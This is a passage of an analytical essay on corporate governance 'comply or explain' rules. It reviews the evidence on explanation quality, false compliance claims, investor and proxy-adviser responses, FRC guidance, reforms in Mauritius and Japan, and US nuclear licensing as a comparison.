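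Experienced readers can also disagree about the same text. The FRC once praised an explanation as "succinct", while Shrives and Brennan considered it limited and general. They concede that their length bands are somewhat arbitrary and that their quality criteria are subjective. Seidl and colleagues had two people sort every passage separately, but they do not report how often the two agreed before discussing their differences.

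Scores also reflect the judgement of whoever designed the scale. Suppose a Dutch company gives a specific reason for one departure and none for another, while a second company gives generic reasons for both. On Hooghiemstra's scale, the first company scores five points and the second scores four. If a specific reason earned three points instead of four, the two would tie. The ranking therefore depends on how much more credit a specific explanation gets than a generic one, and reading the explanations can't determine how much more it should get.

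Word counts and readability scores avoid such disputes, but they measure less of what makes an explanation good. The stronger example above scores badly for its passive sentences, although it makes clear that the nomination committee made the decision. As Shrives and Brennan acknowledge, low readability scores may also partly reflect the code's vocabulary. Any company writing about its "remuneration committee" has to use long words.

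The more serious limitation is that graders assess what a company wrote and cannot tell whether it is true. More than half of the German companies departed from a provision on publishing each executive's pay. One of them, the healthcare group Fresenius, told shareholders that publication would limit its freedom to pay executives based on individual performance and responsibility. Seidl and colleagues classed this as an objection of principle. But Shrives and Brennan report that Andres and Theissen (2008) examined 150 German companies in 2002 and 2003 and found that those paying executives more than average were less likely to follow the recommendations on disclosing pay. Fresenius may have been sincere, but companies that simply preferred not to reveal high pay could have made the same respectable argument, and a reader could not have told the difference.

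Graders may also be too harsh, because they see only published documents. A company may have given its reasons privately to its main shareholders, as Seidl and colleagues point out, but its small shareholders would still not know them.

### Do companies claim compliance falsely?

All the compliance rates above are based on companies' own reports. Before grading explanations, Shrives and Brennan excluded companies that claimed full compliance, and Seidl and colleagues also relied on declared departures. Shrives and Brennan suspect that some claims of full compliance are false, because managers have a motive and the means to hide departures, but they give no estimate and call for further research. The lawyer Mike Flockhart, in *Corporate reporting FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting*, also mentions past concerns about companies that report full compliance.

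Auditors provide little reassurance. In both periods that Shrives and Brennan studied, auditors had to review a company's statement on only nine provisions, including the one on the make-up of the audit committee, which companies departed from more often than almost any other. No auditor raised a concern. The statements on these nine may have been accurate, but the auditors' silence doesn't prove compliance, because there is evidence that they were careless. They used nearly identical wording, and a few referred to the wrong code. In 2004/5, the auditors of six companies mostly cited the seven provisions that they would have had to review under the previous version of the code.

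A company may also be able to claim compliance without lying. Under the British code, companies departed most often from the provision that at least half the board should be non-executive directors "determined by the board to be independent". A board that had too few could reclassify a long-serving director as independent. Outsiders might disagree, but they could hardly show the statement was false, because the code left the decision to the board.

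Researchers could check companies' statements against public facts for some provisions, such as whether the same person is chair and chief executive or whether the chair has served for more than nine years. Outsiders find it much harder to check whether a board reviewed its own performance rigorously. False claims are therefore easiest to make about the provisions that depend most on a company's own account.

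## Do investors respond to departures and explanations?

A company risks little by giving a vague reason or falsely claiming compliance if its shareholders never react. In the model above, *q* stood for the chance that the audience penalises a departure, and researchers have looked for signs of such penalties in share prices, profits and changes of management. There are three separate questions: whether departures lower a company's share price or lose its directors votes, whether a good explanation softens that reaction, and whether companies that depart for good reasons perform as well as companies that comply. The answers can differ. For example, investors might mark down a company's shares because its founder is both chair and chief executive, even if the founder runs it very well, or they might not react even if the founder runs it badly.

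Most of the studies use either return on equity or Tobin's Q. Return on equity is a year's profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital, so it measures how the business is doing. Tobin's Q is the ratio of a company's market value to the accounting value of its assets, so it also reflects what investors expect.

### The identification problem

Suppose that following a code has no effect on profits. Of 100 well-run companies, each earning a 12% return on equity, 80 comply. Of 100 badly run companies, each earning 6%, only 40 comply. The 120 companies that comply then earn 10% on average, and the 80 that depart earn 7.5%. A researcher comparing the two groups might credit the code for the gap of 2.5 percentage points, although good management produced both the higher compliance and the higher returns. Economists call this an identification problem, or endogeneity, because a researcher cannot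 identify the cause from the figures alone.

Performance can also influence compliance, in either direction. A prosperous company may have money to spend on governance, or it may ignore the code because nobody will complain. A struggling company may comply to reassure its shareholders. Ali (2024), in *Real Effects of the German Corporate Governance Code*, reviews 24 studies of the effects of governance codes and disclosure rules on companies. One of them, Hawas and Tse (2016), covered 139 British companies around the financial crisis and found that the need for cheaper funds and renewed shareholder trust gave companies a motive to follow the code. If troubled companies comply more, a simple comparison of companies that comply with those that don't makes compliance look less useful than it is. Because the bias can go either way, discounting all the published results would not correct it.

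Researchers have partial remedies for this problem. Some look for an instrument, meaning something that affects whether a company complies but has no other connection with its performance. Rose (2016), in *Firm Performance and Comply or Explain Disclosure in Corporate Governance*, remarks that good instruments are hard to find in practice. Others account for a company's past results. Event studies, which measure how far a share price moves around an announcement beyond what the wider market would predict, avoid part of the problem. But investors often know the news, such as that the founder chairs the board, before it appears in the annual report.

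### Share prices

Investors in Spain reacted to board changes rather than to statements of compliance alone. In an event study summarised by Rose, Fernández-Rodríguez and colleagues (2004) examined Spanish companies that announced compliance with a national code. Share prices rose abnormally when the announcement emphasised a major restructuring of the board, but isolated announcements had no effect. The study measured price movements from 20 days before each announcement to 20 days after it. Rose considers this a long period, and unrelated news could have moved prices during it.

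Mahr and colleagues (2016) found that departures had no effect on share prices in Germany. They compared companies that declared six or more departures with those that declared two or fewer, over three years from the code's introduction in 2002. According to Ali, even a change in a company's level of compliance made no difference in the long run. Mahr and colleagues concluded that governance reform needs monitoring and legal enforcement, though Ali objects that they did not address the identification problem.

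Shareholders may not mind departures at companies that make them money. MacNeil and Li (2006) studied companies in the FTSE 100, the hundred largest listed in London, that had persistently departed from the British code. They argued that shareholders tolerated this and ignored the reasons as long as the company was profitable. Rose describes their result more cautiously: tolerance was linked "to some extent" with better share price performance.

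The choice of companies makes this hard to interpret. A company stays in the FTSE 100 only while its market value is high, so one that persistently departed from the code and whose shares collapsed would have left the index. But if MacNeil and Li are right that shareholders examine explanations only after returns fall, that is a problem for comply or explain. Nobody tests the explanations in good years, when a founder who is both chair and chief executive may be causing problems that appear later.

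American evidence on prices comes from a mandate, the governance rules that the United States imposed on listed companies in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Chhaochharia and Grinstein (2007) found that, among companies that did not yet follow the rules, large ones earned abnormally high returns and small ones abnormally low returns. They concluded that some of the provisions harmed small companies, which fits the argument for flexibility.

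Studies of the German code have produced conflicting results. Drobetz and colleagues (2004) sent a questionnaire to 253 companies and rated the governance of the 91 that replied. Companies with higher ratings had higher market values. Goncharov and colleagues (2006) also found a positive link between compliance and value, but Bassen and colleagues (2009) found a negative one and Stiglbauer (2010) found none. Kaspereit and colleagues (2015) estimated that following one more of about 80 recommendations lowered the cost of equity, the yearly return that shareholders demand, by 0.17 percentage points. At that rate, a company with ten departures would have to offer shareholders an extra 1.7 percentage points a year, which is a large increase.

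The table draws on Ali's review.

| Study | German companies and period | Link between compliance and value | Tried to solve the identification problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drobetz and colleagues | 91, 1998–2002 | Positive | No |
| Goncharov and colleagues | 61, 2002–2003 | Positive | Yes |
| Mahr and colleagues | 315, three years from 2002 | None | No |
| Bassen and colleagues | 100, 2005 | Negative | No |
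| Stiglbauer | 100, 2007 | None | Yes |
| Kaspereit and colleagues | Listed companies, 2003–2012 | Positive, through a lower cost of equity | Yes |

Ali contrasts the positive result of Drobetz and colleagues with Stiglbauer's finding of no link, and gives the identification problem as one reason for the difference. That problem cannot explain the whole pattern, because two of the three studies that tried to solve it still found a positive link. The studies also used different measures. Drobetz and colleagues rated companies partly on their answers to a governance questionnaire, and companies that respond to such questionnaires may not be typical. The results of Kaspereit and colleagues conflict most directly with those of Mahr and colleagues, since investors who demand a higher return from a company will pay less for its shares. Investors may have begun to use the declarations only after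 the first few years, though this is a guess.

### Whether a good explanation helps

Mahr and colleagues also asked foreign institutional investors to judge the reasons German companies gave for their most frequent departures. The investors considered only a fraction of the reasons acceptable, including some that concerned the company or its industry, and gave no weight to personal matters. Although these investors distinguished between reasons, the same researchers found no effect on prices. Perhaps too few investors read the statements, or those who did thought the differences too small to act on.

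Ullah, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Governance disclosure quality and market valuation of firms in UK and Germany*, tried to measure the value of explanations. They read 600 governance reports from 60 British and 60 German companies for 2007 to 2011 and scored explanations on a five-point scale: one for a missing explanation, two for a generic one or a promise to comply later, three for a description of an alternative practice, four for a partial or temporary departure, and five for detailed reasons specific to the company. Each company's index was the average of its scores, and a company that followed the whole code received five.

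In Britain, each extra point on this index was associated with a Tobin's Q 0.015 higher. That is about 3% of the British average of 0.51, and the gap between the worst and best scores corresponds to about 12%. Ullah and colleagues controlled for each company's value in the previous year and used a statistical method meant to limit the identification problem. When they replaced their index with a commercial governance score, they again found a link in Britain and no reliable one in Germany.

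Their German estimate was larger, at 0.039 for each point, but so imprecise that the true figure could easily be zero. Ullah and colleagues say in their introduction that the link holds in both countries, and they conclude that comply or explain works well in both, but their results support these claims only for Britain.

Even the British result does not show that investors reward good explanations. The index gives five points for both full compliance and the best explanations, and at least half of the British scores were fives, so the link might come entirely from companies that complied. The score also does not depend on the number of departures, so a company with twenty departures and a detailed reason for each scores five, while a company with a single unexplained departure scores one.

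Ali studied German companies from 2015 to 2018 and compared different kinds of explanation. Among large companies, both specific and generic explanations were associated with weaker performance. Small companies that complied partly or described an alternative practice also performed worse. Ali suggests that explanations may signal underlying problems and that the market may prefer compliance to any explanation.

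But poor performance could itself be causing the departures, because directors leave and plans change when a company is in trouble. Ali's overall index, which combines compliance with the quality of explanations, was also negatively associated with performance. If investors simply preferred compliance, companies with higher scores should perform better.

A convincing test would compare companies that departed from the same provision at the same time and differed only in the reasons they gave. None of these studies comes close. It remains plausible that a good explanation softens the market's reaction, but the evidence is weak and the German results conflict with it.

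### Whether companies with good reasons perform as well

Researchers have found more support for the idea that a justified departure does not harm a company. Arcot and Bruno (2011) scored British companies with an index that gave low marks to uninformative explanations. According to Ullah and colleagues, companies that either complied fully or fully explained their departures had better operating performance. Arcot and Bruno argued that there should be no difference between a company that complies and one that departs for valid reasons and discloses them in full.

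Luo and Salterio studied about 650 Canadian companies in 2006, using a scoring system that ranked an explained alternative above compliance. The companies' scores were strongly linked with Tobin's Q and weakly linked with return on equity. Both links faded when the same companies were scored conventionally for the same year, with only the credit for explained alternatives changed. If those alternatives had mostly been excuses, giving them the highest marks should have weakened the link with value.

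This is the closest thing to an answer to Oldham, who wanted grounds for believing that boards with good reasons were better governed than boards with none. But it is only an association, and one year of data cannot establish the direction of influence.

Rose scored 155 Danish companies on 71 recommendations for the financial year 2010. A company earned one point for each recommendation it followed or gave a reasonable explanation for not following. It earned nothing for a poor explanation or a false claim of compliance. Each extra point was associated with a return on equity 1.3 percentage points higher.

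That figure looks too large to take at face value. The median company scored 66, so by this estimate a company with a perfect score would earn 6.5 percentage points more for following or properly explaining just five more recommendations. Returns in the sample averaged -4% and went as low as -218%, so a few companies with disastrous losses may have strongly influenced the result. Rose expected governance to affect profits only after some time, but with a one-year lag the link was no longer significant at the usual level. It was not significant with a version of Tobin's Q either. He warns against overstating the findings and accepts that good performance may lead to better disclosure.

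Good explanations supplied only about a tenth of the points that Danish companies earned, so the study is mainly about compliance. It also gives a rare estimate of how often companies falsely claim to comply. The companies claimed to follow a recommendation 9,511 times, and Rose judged 499 of those claims, about 5%, to be wrong. The true share is probably higher, because he accepted every claim that outsiders could not check.

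A larger study by Renders and colleagues (2010) helps explain why a few departures may do little damage. It used commercial governance ratings of Europe's biggest companies from 1999 to 2003 and tried to correct for the identification problem. Better ratings were associated with higher market value but not significantly with operating performance, and each further improvement brought a smaller benefit. Rose cautions that such ratings may overlook legal and institutional differences between countries. But if the shrinking benefit is real, a company that already follows most of a code gains little from the last few provisions.

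### Chief executives after Cadbury

A more direct test of a governance code is whether boards get better at replacing chief executives who perform badly. *The Cadbury Committee, Corporate Performance, and Top Management Turnover* (Dahya, McConnell and Travlos, 2002) compared British companies before and after the 1992 code. After the code, chief executives left more often, and their departures were more strongly linked to poor performance. The stronger link was concentrated in companies that adopted the code's recommendations on outside directors and on separating the chair from the chief executive.

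This design is stronger than a comparison of companies in a single year, because each company's earlier record shows what its board was like before the code. But companies chose whether to adopt the recommendations, and boards that already meant to be tougher may have been more willing to do so, so the design cannot fully separate the effect of adoption from that prior intention. Still, the pattern is consistent with a review by Dedman (2002), which, according to Ullah and colleagues, linked compliance with stronger board oversight, less earnings manipulation and better disciplining of executives.

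Both studies are evidence that the benchmark was worth following, as the model above assumes. They do not show whether a company that departed from it and explained itself well had an equally alert board. If anything, they raise the standard for explanations. For example, a founder who keeps both jobs has to show that somebody on the board could still remove her.

### Scattered shareholders, foreign investors and index funds

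When many people each own a small part of a company, none of them gains much by challenging it. Suppose that questioning a poor explanation would cost a shareholder £100,000 in staff time and raise the company's value by £5 million. A shareholder with 1% of the shares would gain only £50,000 and so lose money, although the shareholders together would be far better off. Rose calls this the free-rider problem, because the passive shareholders share the gain without paying any of the cost.

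Scattered owners also need public explanations the most, because they have no seat on the board where they could ask for reasons. Ullah and colleagues cite figures showing that about 63% of British companies were widely held, compared with 10% of German ones. They suggest that disclosure matters less to investors in Germany because shareholders and employees have representatives on the supervisory board, which narrows the information gap. That would explain a link in Britain and none in Germany, but the two countries differ in many other ways. For example, German companies had a weaker duty to give reasons during the study period.

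Rose reports that Warning (2011) found German companies least likely to comply when ownership was either very scattered or very concentrated, and most likely when it was moderately concentrated. Plausibly, scattered owners cannot press the board and a dominant owner does not need the code, while a few medium-sized shareholders have reason to want compliance and can press the board for it.

Foreign investors in the survey by Mahr and colleagues distinguished between reasons for departures, though they rejected most of them. This is some evidence that foreign shareholders don't just count departures, even though they know less about local circumstances. Companies may also explain themselves better when they have an audience abroad. German companies with a foreign stock market listing scored higher on the index Ullah and colleagues used, but the researchers attribute this to the disclosure rules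 of foreign markets rather than to foreign shareholders.

Index funds hold every company in a stock market index, so they cannot sell a company's shares when they dislike its explanation. They can still vote and press the board in private, but a fund with thousands of holdings has little time for each one. The available evidence concerns institutional investors in general. Ullah and colleagues found lower market values at companies where institutions held more shares in blocks of at least 5%, which they interpret as a sign of weak monitoring. The link was weak in Britain and clearer in Germany.

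They also found, however, that British companies with larger institutional holdings scored higher on the index. This suggests either that these investors ask for compliance or good reasons, or that they prefer to buy shares in companies that already provide them. So the common complaint that large investors ignore explanations is not well established. The figures also do not separate index funds from other institutions.

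### Votes and proxy advisers

Institutional investors that do not want to study each company can buy voting recommendations from proxy advisers. Companies complain that these advisers mark down any departure, whatever the reason. This complaint contains two claims, that advisers influence votes and that they disregard explanations.

The evidence that proxy advisers influence votes is good, although it comes from American votes on executive pay. In *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, Malenko and Shen (2016) studied Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the largest adviser, which looked more closely at a company's pay if its shareholder returns fell below a cutoff. Companies just above and just below the cutoff were otherwise similar, so Malenko and Shen could separate the effect of the advice from the quality of the company, which the studies of codes have struggled to do. They found that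 a negative ISS recommendation reduced support by about 25 percentage points in 2010 and 2011.

Their result does not show how advisers treat a company that departs from a code and explains itself well. If advisers consider the reasons, their influence is useful, because one careful reader can inform hundreds of investors who would never have read the report. If they apply a checklist, a company with a good reason loses as many votes as one with a bad reason. In the model's terms, *s* is then high and the audience cannot tell firm A from firm B.

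Some intermediaries reward adoption over explanation. Luo and Salterio report that the Canadian press regularly covers companies' adoption of the recommended practices and publishes rankings based on it. In such a ranking, a company that explains its alternative well can lose marks just as one that explains nothing does. Even so, most of the Canadian companies did not adopt all of the practices.

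## Have guidance, monitoring or law improved the explanations?

British rule-makers have raised their demands on explanations several times, as Shrives and Brennan show in an article for Board Agenda. In 1992 the Cadbury Committee asked only for "reasons". In 1995 the Greenbury Committee wanted companies to "explain and justify" a departure, and in 1998 the Hampel Committee wanted them to refer to their own special circumstances. By 2010 the code called for careful and clear explanations, and in 2012 the FRC added that they should be convincing. The earlier changes in wording seem to have achieved little, since the share of specific explanations in the FTSE 350 fell slightly between 2004/5 and 2011/12.

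### Guidance on what to write

In December 2011 the FRC held two meetings between companies and senior investors to establish what each side meant by an explanation. According to the FRC's *What constitutes an explanation under 'comply or explain'?* (2012), both sides wanted much the same elements as are in the present guidance: background, a convincing rationale, limits on any added risk and, for a temporary departure, an end date. The FRC also wanted to show that the existing system could improve without letting regulators decide whether an explanation was complete, an idea the European Commission had floated.

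At that point, two thirds of the FTSE 350 companies with departures explained them in meaningful detail, according to a survey by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton that the FRC cited. Ten months after the paper, the FRC was still concerned about quality. It complained that some companies simply stated that their arrangements were appropriate, according to the blog Corporate Law and Governance (2012). Ten months is a short time, though, because companies revise their explanations once a year.

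The guidance of February 2021 allows a better test, because the FRC examined 100 annual reports before it and another 100 afterwards. In the first sample it found 74 departures and considered only four of the explanations high quality. One company did not acknowledge departing from the nine-year limit on a chair's service, although its chair had sat on the board for over 20 years. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2021) therefore called for companies to declare every departure and gave five criteria for explaining it. Four resemble the points from 2012, and the fifth is that the explanation should be understandable and persuasive. The FRC printed an explanation by Rolls-Royce as a model.

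The results of the second sample are in the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (November 2021). The figures for full compliance come from *FRC publishes reviews of reporting in 2021/22* (2022), a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer.

| Measure | 2020, before the guidance | 2021, after the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies claiming full compliance, out of 100 | 58 | 36 |
| Companies declaring a departure on executive pensions | 11 | 27 |
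| Share of companies with unaligned pensions that declared it | 16% | 43% |
| Companies declaring that the chair had served too long | 9 | 16 |
| Quality of explanations | 4 of 74 high quality | "Not significantly improved" |

The third row is the most informative because it covers only companies that had departed from the code. The percentages imply that about 58 companies did not disclose their departures on pensions in 2020, and about 36 did not in 2021. Companies had become more candid. The guidance probably helped, but the FRC had also criticised them publicly in November 2020, and there was no comparable group without the guidance.

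Companies' explanations did not improve at the same pace. In 2022 the FRC again found too few meaningful explanations. FM magazine's *UK FRC* reports that in 2023 the regulator found some companies said when they would comply but not why they weren't already complying.

These assessments are hard to compare because the set of companies that explain keeps changing. Suppose ten companies explain a departure, five of them well. If three of the poor explainers start complying, five of the remaining seven explanations are good, so the success rate rises from 50% to 71% although no explanation has improved. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud saw something like this in Britain, where companies with poor explanations moved to compliance faster than companies with good ones. A campaign urging companies to admit departures pushes the rate down, because it brings in reluctant companies that have never explained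 anything before.

The British reviews fit this pattern only partly. The FRC criticised explanations in 2021, 2022 and 2023, when more than 60 companies in each sample declared a departure, and praised them in 2025, when only 25 did. But it also called for better explanations in 2024, when only 28 companies declared a departure. Following the same companies from year to year would separate the two effects, but the FRC's samples do not allow this.

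The FRC relaxed its guidance in March 2026. In 2021 it had expected companies to address all five criteria. *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) calls the criteria "a helpful checklist" and lets companies decide how far to address each one. The FRC also dropped its warning against relying on the previous year's explanation. It still found that explanations for departing from Provision 9, which covers matters including the chair's independence, were often vague, although it had devoted an appendix to that provision in 2021. In 2026 it reprinted nearly the same three bad examples.

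The European Commission issued non-binding guidance for the whole EU in Recommendation 2014/208/EU. Under it, a company should describe how it has departed from the code, why, how it took the decision, what it does instead and, if the departure is temporary, when it will comply. The company should also make its explanations easy to find, for example by grouping them in one section. The FRC's lists do not include how the company took the decision. That information could show a reader whether independent directors had agreed to the departure or the chief executive had simply wanted it.

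Britain changed little in response. According to Board Agenda's *FRC responds to governance recommendations* (2015), the FRC replied that its code already met the Recommendation, because a board approves the governance statement and must therefore approve any departure from the code. Since this is true of every company, shareholders cannot learn from it how a particular board reached its decision.

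### Should a regulator read the explanations?

Andrew Keay, a professor of company law at Leeds, argued in 2014 that a regulator should oversee whether companies' explanations under comply or explain are adequate. The system relies on shareholders to challenge poor explanations, but many do not, and no public body does it for them.

Shrives and Brennan reach a similar view in their Board Agenda article. They recommend an oversight body modelled on the Financial Reporting Review Panel, which examined the quality of companies' accounts. They would not make the code itself compulsory, because they expect "comply-or-else" to lead companies to misreport their compliance.

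The FRC objected to such proposals in 2012. It argued that explanations are addressed to shareholders, who provide the capital and bear the remaining risk, and that a regulator should support their judgement, not replace it. By November 2021 it had moved some way towards Keay's position. It expected to become a new body, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority, and to gain more powers against companies that did not explain their departures effectively. But in March 2026 the FRC was still issuing the guidance under its own name, without mentioning penalties for weak explanations. British experience therefore does not show whether Keay's remedy works.

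The Swedish Corporate Governance Board, which oversees Sweden's code, is wary of guidelines on explanations because they might lead to boilerplate, according to a Board Agenda article by Lars-Erik Forsgårdh, a former chairman of the European Confederation of Directors' Associations (ecoDa). A company that knows the official headings can write a sentence under each and still reveal very little. The board is also troubled by Sweden's high compliance rate. If every company complies, the code becomes compulsory in practice and can no longer set a higher standard than most companies already meet.

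This objection is to detailed instructions, and Sweden does have oversight. The Stockholm stock exchange checks individual companies in rotation, while the board assesses how well the code works overall. But the objection would still apply to Keay's regulator, which would have to give grounds each time it rejected an explanation. Other companies would learn from those grounds what wording was safe.

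British evidence gives only limited support to the Swedish fear that guidance encourages boilerplate. In one of the FRC's examples of bad explanations, a company said only that its non-executive directors "have determined that [the Chair] continues to lead the Board effectively". It gave no background, risks or timescale. The company wrote this without a template, before the 2021 guidance existed. Boilerplate evidently appears even without detailed guidance, so withholding guidance would not prevent it, though guidance may make the boilerplate tidier.

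There is also little evidence that monitoring has improved explanations. Forsgårdh describes an October 2015 ecoDa survey which found that compliance was increasing considerably across Europe, but that the quality of explanations still needed work. Monitors differed in whether they examined every listed company or only a sample, and in whether they interviewed boards or read only published documents, which makes it difficult to compare countries and find out which approach works best. The FRC also monitors explanations through its own reviews, but it does not name the companies behind its examples of bad explanations, which spares them the embarrassment that might make them write better ones.

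### Asking investors to look harder

If explanations are poor because investors ignore them, a duty on investors might help. Britain introduced a Stewardship Code in 2010, under which asset managers and pension funds report on how they oversee the companies they invest in. In its December 2012 report on both codes, the FRC said that market developments had created "a challenging environment for stewardship".

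No before-and-after study isolates the Stewardship Code's effect on explanations, but the FRC's later statements are discouraging. In 2024 the FRC was urging investors and proxy advisers to accept cogent explanations, according to the IR Society's *FRC's latest review of corporate governance reporting*. In March 2026 it acknowledged a culture of suspicion towards departures among companies, investors and their advisers, according to a press release reposted by CAalley. The FRC believes companies respond by declaring full compliance even when an alternative would serve shareholders better.

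A stewardship duty can make this worse. An investor with thousands of holdings can show that it takes governance seriously by voting against every departure, which takes much less work than reading the reasons. The FRC now encourages investors to write flexibility into their voting policies, which addresses the right problem, but it does not require them to do so.

### What happened when Mauritius switched to "apply and explain"

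Mauritius adopted a comply or explain code in 2004. Some companies followed the easy requirements and ignored inconvenient ones, such as disclosing how they set directors' pay. Their explanations were often brief or missing. In 2016 a new code told companies to apply eight broad principles and explain how they did so. A company cannot satisfy this rule by claiming full compliance in one sentence, the loophole that worried Becht.

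*Exploring the Quality of Corporate Governance Disclosure* examines 86 annual reports under the new code, 47 from the financial year 2018–19 and 39 from the next. The researchers checked each report against 97 items, such as whether the company published its audit committee's terms of reference. A company earned a point for disclosing an item or explaining its absence. The average score was 0.59 out of 1 in both years, and companies ranged from 0.19 to 0.80. In the first year, fewer than 40% of companies both arranged their explanations under the code's principles and made clear whether they had applied the code in full. The researchers conclude that the claimed advantages of "apply and explain" have not yet appeared in Mauritius.

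But they did not score reports from before the change the same way, so the average of 0.59 may be an improvement or a decline. They also awarded points for very minimal disclosures, so the index measures the breadth of a company's disclosures better than the quality of its explanations. Two large shareholders control about half of the listed companies in Mauritius, so many companies have little need to persuade outside investors under either rule.

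The switch had a clearer effect on where companies put their explanations. The 2004 code required them to use a dedicated governance report, which helped readers, while the 2016 code asked only for explanations somewhere in the annual report. By 2019–20, 38.5% of companies scattered theirs across several sections.

Britain takes the same approach with large private companies, asking them to explain everything under a separate set of principles. Mondaq's *FRC review of corporate governance reporting by large private companies* describes their reporting as generally strong on risk management and relations with stakeholders, but still weaker on purpose, board composition and pay.

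### Whether the rule's legal status matters

A government can put the duty to explain into a statute or leave it to a stock exchange or an industry body. Galle's study compared five countries where comply or explain rested on statute, self-regulation or a mixture. She found that compliance was high but the explanations were insufficient, and linked both results to company size and to how long a country had used comply or explain.

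Because the quality of explanations is linked to experience, it is hard to tell whether the legal form affects it. Britain had relied on a listing rule since 1993, while German companies had worked under a statute only since 2002. If British explanations are better, the reason may be that British companies had nine more years of practice.

The content of the duty seems to matter more than who imposes it. The German statute required companies only to declare departures, whereas the lower-ranking British listing rule required them to give reasons. In 2006, British companies left out reasons far less often than German ones, though part of that gap is probably due to Germany's dominant shareholders.

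A government can also turn a code's provision into binding law. Companies then can't explain their way out of that provision, so bad explanations for it are no longer a problem. The FRC gave two arguments against this in 2012. Fully independent audit committees were already normal in Britain well before an EU law required listed companies to have an audit committee with at least one independent member, so the law set a lower standard than the code had achieved. And FTSE 350 companies already followed 96% of the provisions that applied to them, so legislation could raise compliance by at most four percentage points.

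The audit committee example supports Cadbury's prediction that a statute would set a minimum standard. The argument based on the 96% figure is weaker because it treats all provisions as equally important. If the remaining 4% includes a founder whom nobody can remove, one well-chosen law could bring a large improvement. The FRC conceded in the same paper that a few egregious departures could undermine support for the whole system.

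### Japan shortens its code

ACCA (2012), an accountancy body, warned the FRC in a consultation on the British code that companies have more boxes to tick as codes become more detailed. Japan's Financial Services Agency and the Tokyo Stock Exchange have now taken the opposite approach, finalising a shorter Corporate Governance Code on 21 July 2026, the third revision since the code took effect in 2015 (Watanabe, 2026).

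The old code had general principles, principles and more detailed supplementary principles, and comply or explain applied to all three. The revision abolishes the supplementary principles. The authorities promoted their most important contents to full principles, deleted what duplicated other provisions or the law, and moved much of the rest into new interpretive guidance. Companies must now comply or explain only for the general principles and the principles. In return, the authorities expect careful explanations instead of template wording.

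One provision shows why they were dissatisfied. Japanese companies often hold shares in their business partners, and under the code a company was not supposed to obstruct a partner that wanted to sell its stake in the company. The reported compliance rate reached 99.8%, yet some companies reportedly hindered such sales. The revision makes the provision a full principle and describes the usual tactic, hinting that the company will cut back its business with the seller. The authorities added that a company that declares compliance while applying such pressure could have a serious governance problem. The rule is now clearer, but outsiders still cannot easily see the pressure.

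The consultation received comments from 147 individuals and organisations, and many supported the change. Critics feared that fewer disclosure items would make companies harder to compare, and that investors might see the move to guidance as a retreat. The authorities replied that the relocated and deleted material is still important and that cutting companies' costs was not the only aim.

The critics have a point that companies are hard to compare. Under the revised code, a board must analyse why shareholders opposed a proposal if a "considerable number" voted against it. Some respondents wanted a fixed threshold, such as the 20% in the British code. The authorities declined, because the right figure depends on who owns the company, and suggested that each company could set its own. So if a quarter of the votes go against the board's pay plan, one company may have to analyse the result while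 another does not.

Companies have until the end of July 2027 to file their first reports under the new code, so no one can check whether the explanations have improved until then.

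## What changes when a regulator or court judges the explanation?

No regulator judges the reasons that British companies give for departing from the governance code, so evidence of what difference a regulator would make has to come from other fields. The benchmark is optional in law in all three fields discussed here. An American company must convince a regulator before its nuclear plant can run. A British employer may have to convince a criminal court after an accident. A national bank supervisor in the EU only has to tell an EU agency its reasons.

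| | US nuclear licensing | British workplace safety | EU bank supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who explains | Applicant for a licence | Employer on trial | National supervisor |
| When | In the application | During the trial | Within two months of a guideline's issue |
| Who judges | The nuclear regulator | A criminal court | Nobody with power to reject the reasons |
| Burden of proof | Applicant must show that its alternative meets the regulations | Employer must prove that it met the legal duty another way | None, since stating reasons is enough |
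| After a bad explanation | No licence until the applicant puts it right | The court takes the disputed point as proved | The agency publishes the non-compliance |

### Nuclear licensing in the United States

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. Its staff review applications against the Standard Review Plan, a 19-chapter manual describing ways to meet the NRC's regulations that the staff have found acceptable. Applicants may deviate from the plan's criteria because there may be other acceptable ways to meet the regulations, according to the NRC's *NUREG-0800, Standard Review Plan, Introduction* (2011), a draft revision of the plan's opening chapter.

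Section 50.34(h) of those regulations, which the Commission approved in 1982, imposes the duty to explain on companies that want to operate a light-water reactor, the usual type, in which ordinary water cools the fuel. An applicant must compare its plant with the edition of the plan in effect six months before the NRC dockets the application. It must describe every difference in design features, analytical techniques and procedures, and explain how each alternative is an acceptable way of complying with the regulation behind the plan's criterion. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, lists a parallel duty for companies that want the NRC to certify a standard reactor design.

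This is much stricter than the British listing rule, which accepts any reason. Suppose the plan describes one method of calculating how hot the fuel would get if a pipe broke. An applicant can use a newer method, but can't justify the choice just by saying that the old one was expensive or that its board preferred the new one. It has to show that the new method demonstrates compliance with the safety regulation. The regulation itself is mandatory, and comply or explain applies only to how the applicant meets it.

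NRC staff treat their review as an independent audit of the applicant's analysis, and they do their own calculations for the equipment that matters most to safety. They must also document their own reasoning. Under an older NRC staff procedure for construction permits, the applicant gave the basis for every deviation and the staff recorded why each one was acceptable. The NRC also applies a kind of comply or explain to its own reviewers, since a reviewer who wants to skip a check in the review plan needs a manager's approval and must document the scope of the review.

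The burden of proof stays with the applicant throughout. As the NRC's *Alignment of Licensing Processes and Lessons Learned from New Reactor Licensing* (2021) explains, a company needs the NRC's approval before it can build or operate a plant, so the staff don't have to prove that a poor explanation is wrong. They can withhold approval until they get the information they ask for. They may also stop a weak application earlier, since the NRC has planned to be stricter about which applications it accepts for review.

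A company that wants to depart from a regulation, and not just from the plan, ordinarily needs an exemption. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has called exemptions "inefficient" and "not predictable", Power Magazine reports. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule of July 2026, would let applicants deviate without an exemption from the General Design Criteria, a set of basic requirements for reactors. It would also let companies request alternatives to more of the NRC's requirements on technical codes and standards. The NRC can grant such a request if the alternative would provide an acceptable level of quality and safety, or if the normal requirement would cause hardship without a compensating gain in quality or safety. The second ground writes the argument for flexibility into law. If the NRC adopts these changes, some of its mandates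 will move closer to comply or explain, though the NRC will still judge the reasons.

### Approved codes in British workplace safety

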